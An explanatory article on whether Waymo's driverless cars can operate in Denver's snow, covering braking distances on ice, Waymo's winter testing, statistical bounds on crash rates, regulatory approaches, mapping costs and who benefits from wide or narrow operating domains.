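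Traffic lights mean the same thing in both cities, and pedestrians still want to cross the road. The formula for braking distance is also the same, but the friction differs. At 25 mph, a car needs about 9 metres to brake to a stop on a dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7, about 32 metres on snow with a coefficient of 0.2, and about 64 metres on ice with a coefficient of 0.1. The car therefore has to estimate the friction before it needs to brake.

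Other changes are harder to put in a formula. Snow covers lane markings and parts of signs, and snowbanks can hide pedestrians. The Denver Gazette (2025) mentions melted snow that refreezes at night and potholes caused by repeated freezing and thawing.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes how the company prepares its cars for winter. Waymo studies the different kinds of winter conditions, builds the system to tell snow, slush and ice apart, tests it on roads, on closed courses and in simulation, and then sets rules for when the cars will operate. The cars have heated, self-cleaning sensors, slow down when they detect less grip, and share what they detect with the rest of the local fleet.

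Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow by October 2025. If that meant 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on the injury crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human benchmark of 3.77. Lowering the bound to 3.77 would take about 800,000 snowy miles without an injury crash, or eight winters if 50 cars each drove 100 miles on 20 snowy days a year.

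Testing in Denver helped little because the winter was warm and dry. Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* quotes Waymo's reply that "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet". This is true in that every car can receive the same software, but Waymo must still assume that lessons from lake-effect snow in the Midwest apply to Denver. That is a much smaller assumption than applying lessons from Phoenix would require. Snow also often makes up less than 5% of the data, according to *Is Waymo ready for winter?*.

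| Approach | What the applicant would have to show for Denver | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Competency | Each relevant behaviour meets a pass mark on snow, slush and ice | How the car handles combinations nobody tested |
| Step-by-step enlargement | Good results in light snow on slow streets before heavier snow or faster roads | Performance in the next, harder conditions and in rare storms |
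| Response to the unfamiliar | The car notices when snow exceeds its limit and finds a safe place to stop | Whether it could drive in that snow, and what happens if the whole fleet stops |
| Liability | Insurance that covers losses in winter | Whether the crash rate will be acceptable |

The approaches work well together. The authority could require competency tests first, then allow the cars to drive only in light snow, require them to withdraw before heavier snow, and make insurance a condition throughout. After several winters, there might be good evidence that the cars can drive safely in Denver's snow. The declared domain would then include snow, though it might still exclude freezing rain.

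When Waymo's Denver service opened, the company had not said whether its cars would drive in snow, TNW reports. More evidence may come from Detroit, where Waymo began driverless tests in October (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*). In November, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) still treated winter performance there as an open question for Waymo and Tesla.

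### What a new city costs

The published figures for preparing Denver cover cars and months but not dollars. According to Westword, a dozen Waymo cars spent five months mapping the city with employees in the driver's seat. Assuming one full-time employee per car, that is about five person-years. Chuang (2026), in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*, dates the start of testing to September 2025, so the whole process took about a year. Waymo had hoped to open early in 2026.

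An operator has to pay to map each city separately, but its work on driving in snow can serve every cold city. The cost of that work per city falls as the operator adds more cold cities, so an operator planning to serve Denver, Detroit and Minneapolis has more reason to pay for it than one planning to serve Denver alone.

### Who gains from a wide or a narrow domain?

A narrow domain usually benefits the operator at first. The operator needs less evidence for approval, and its crash rate looks better because its cars avoid the hardest miles. People outside the area get no service, and people inside it may lose theirs in a snowstorm, when walking or waiting for a bus is most unpleasant.

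A wide domain benefits manufacturers that sell cars to private owners, because few people will pay much for a feature that stops working at the edge of a city. It also benefits people who cannot drive. SAE International notes that only a Level 5 vehicle would give them all the mobility drivers get from an ordinary car. Other road users bear part of the risk, although they did not choose the system and gain little from it.

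Operators can also declare a wide domain and use only part of it, as Waymo does in California. An outsider who reads the declaration may then overestimate what the cars do. An authority could help prevent this by requiring operators to publish when, where and why they kept their cars parked.
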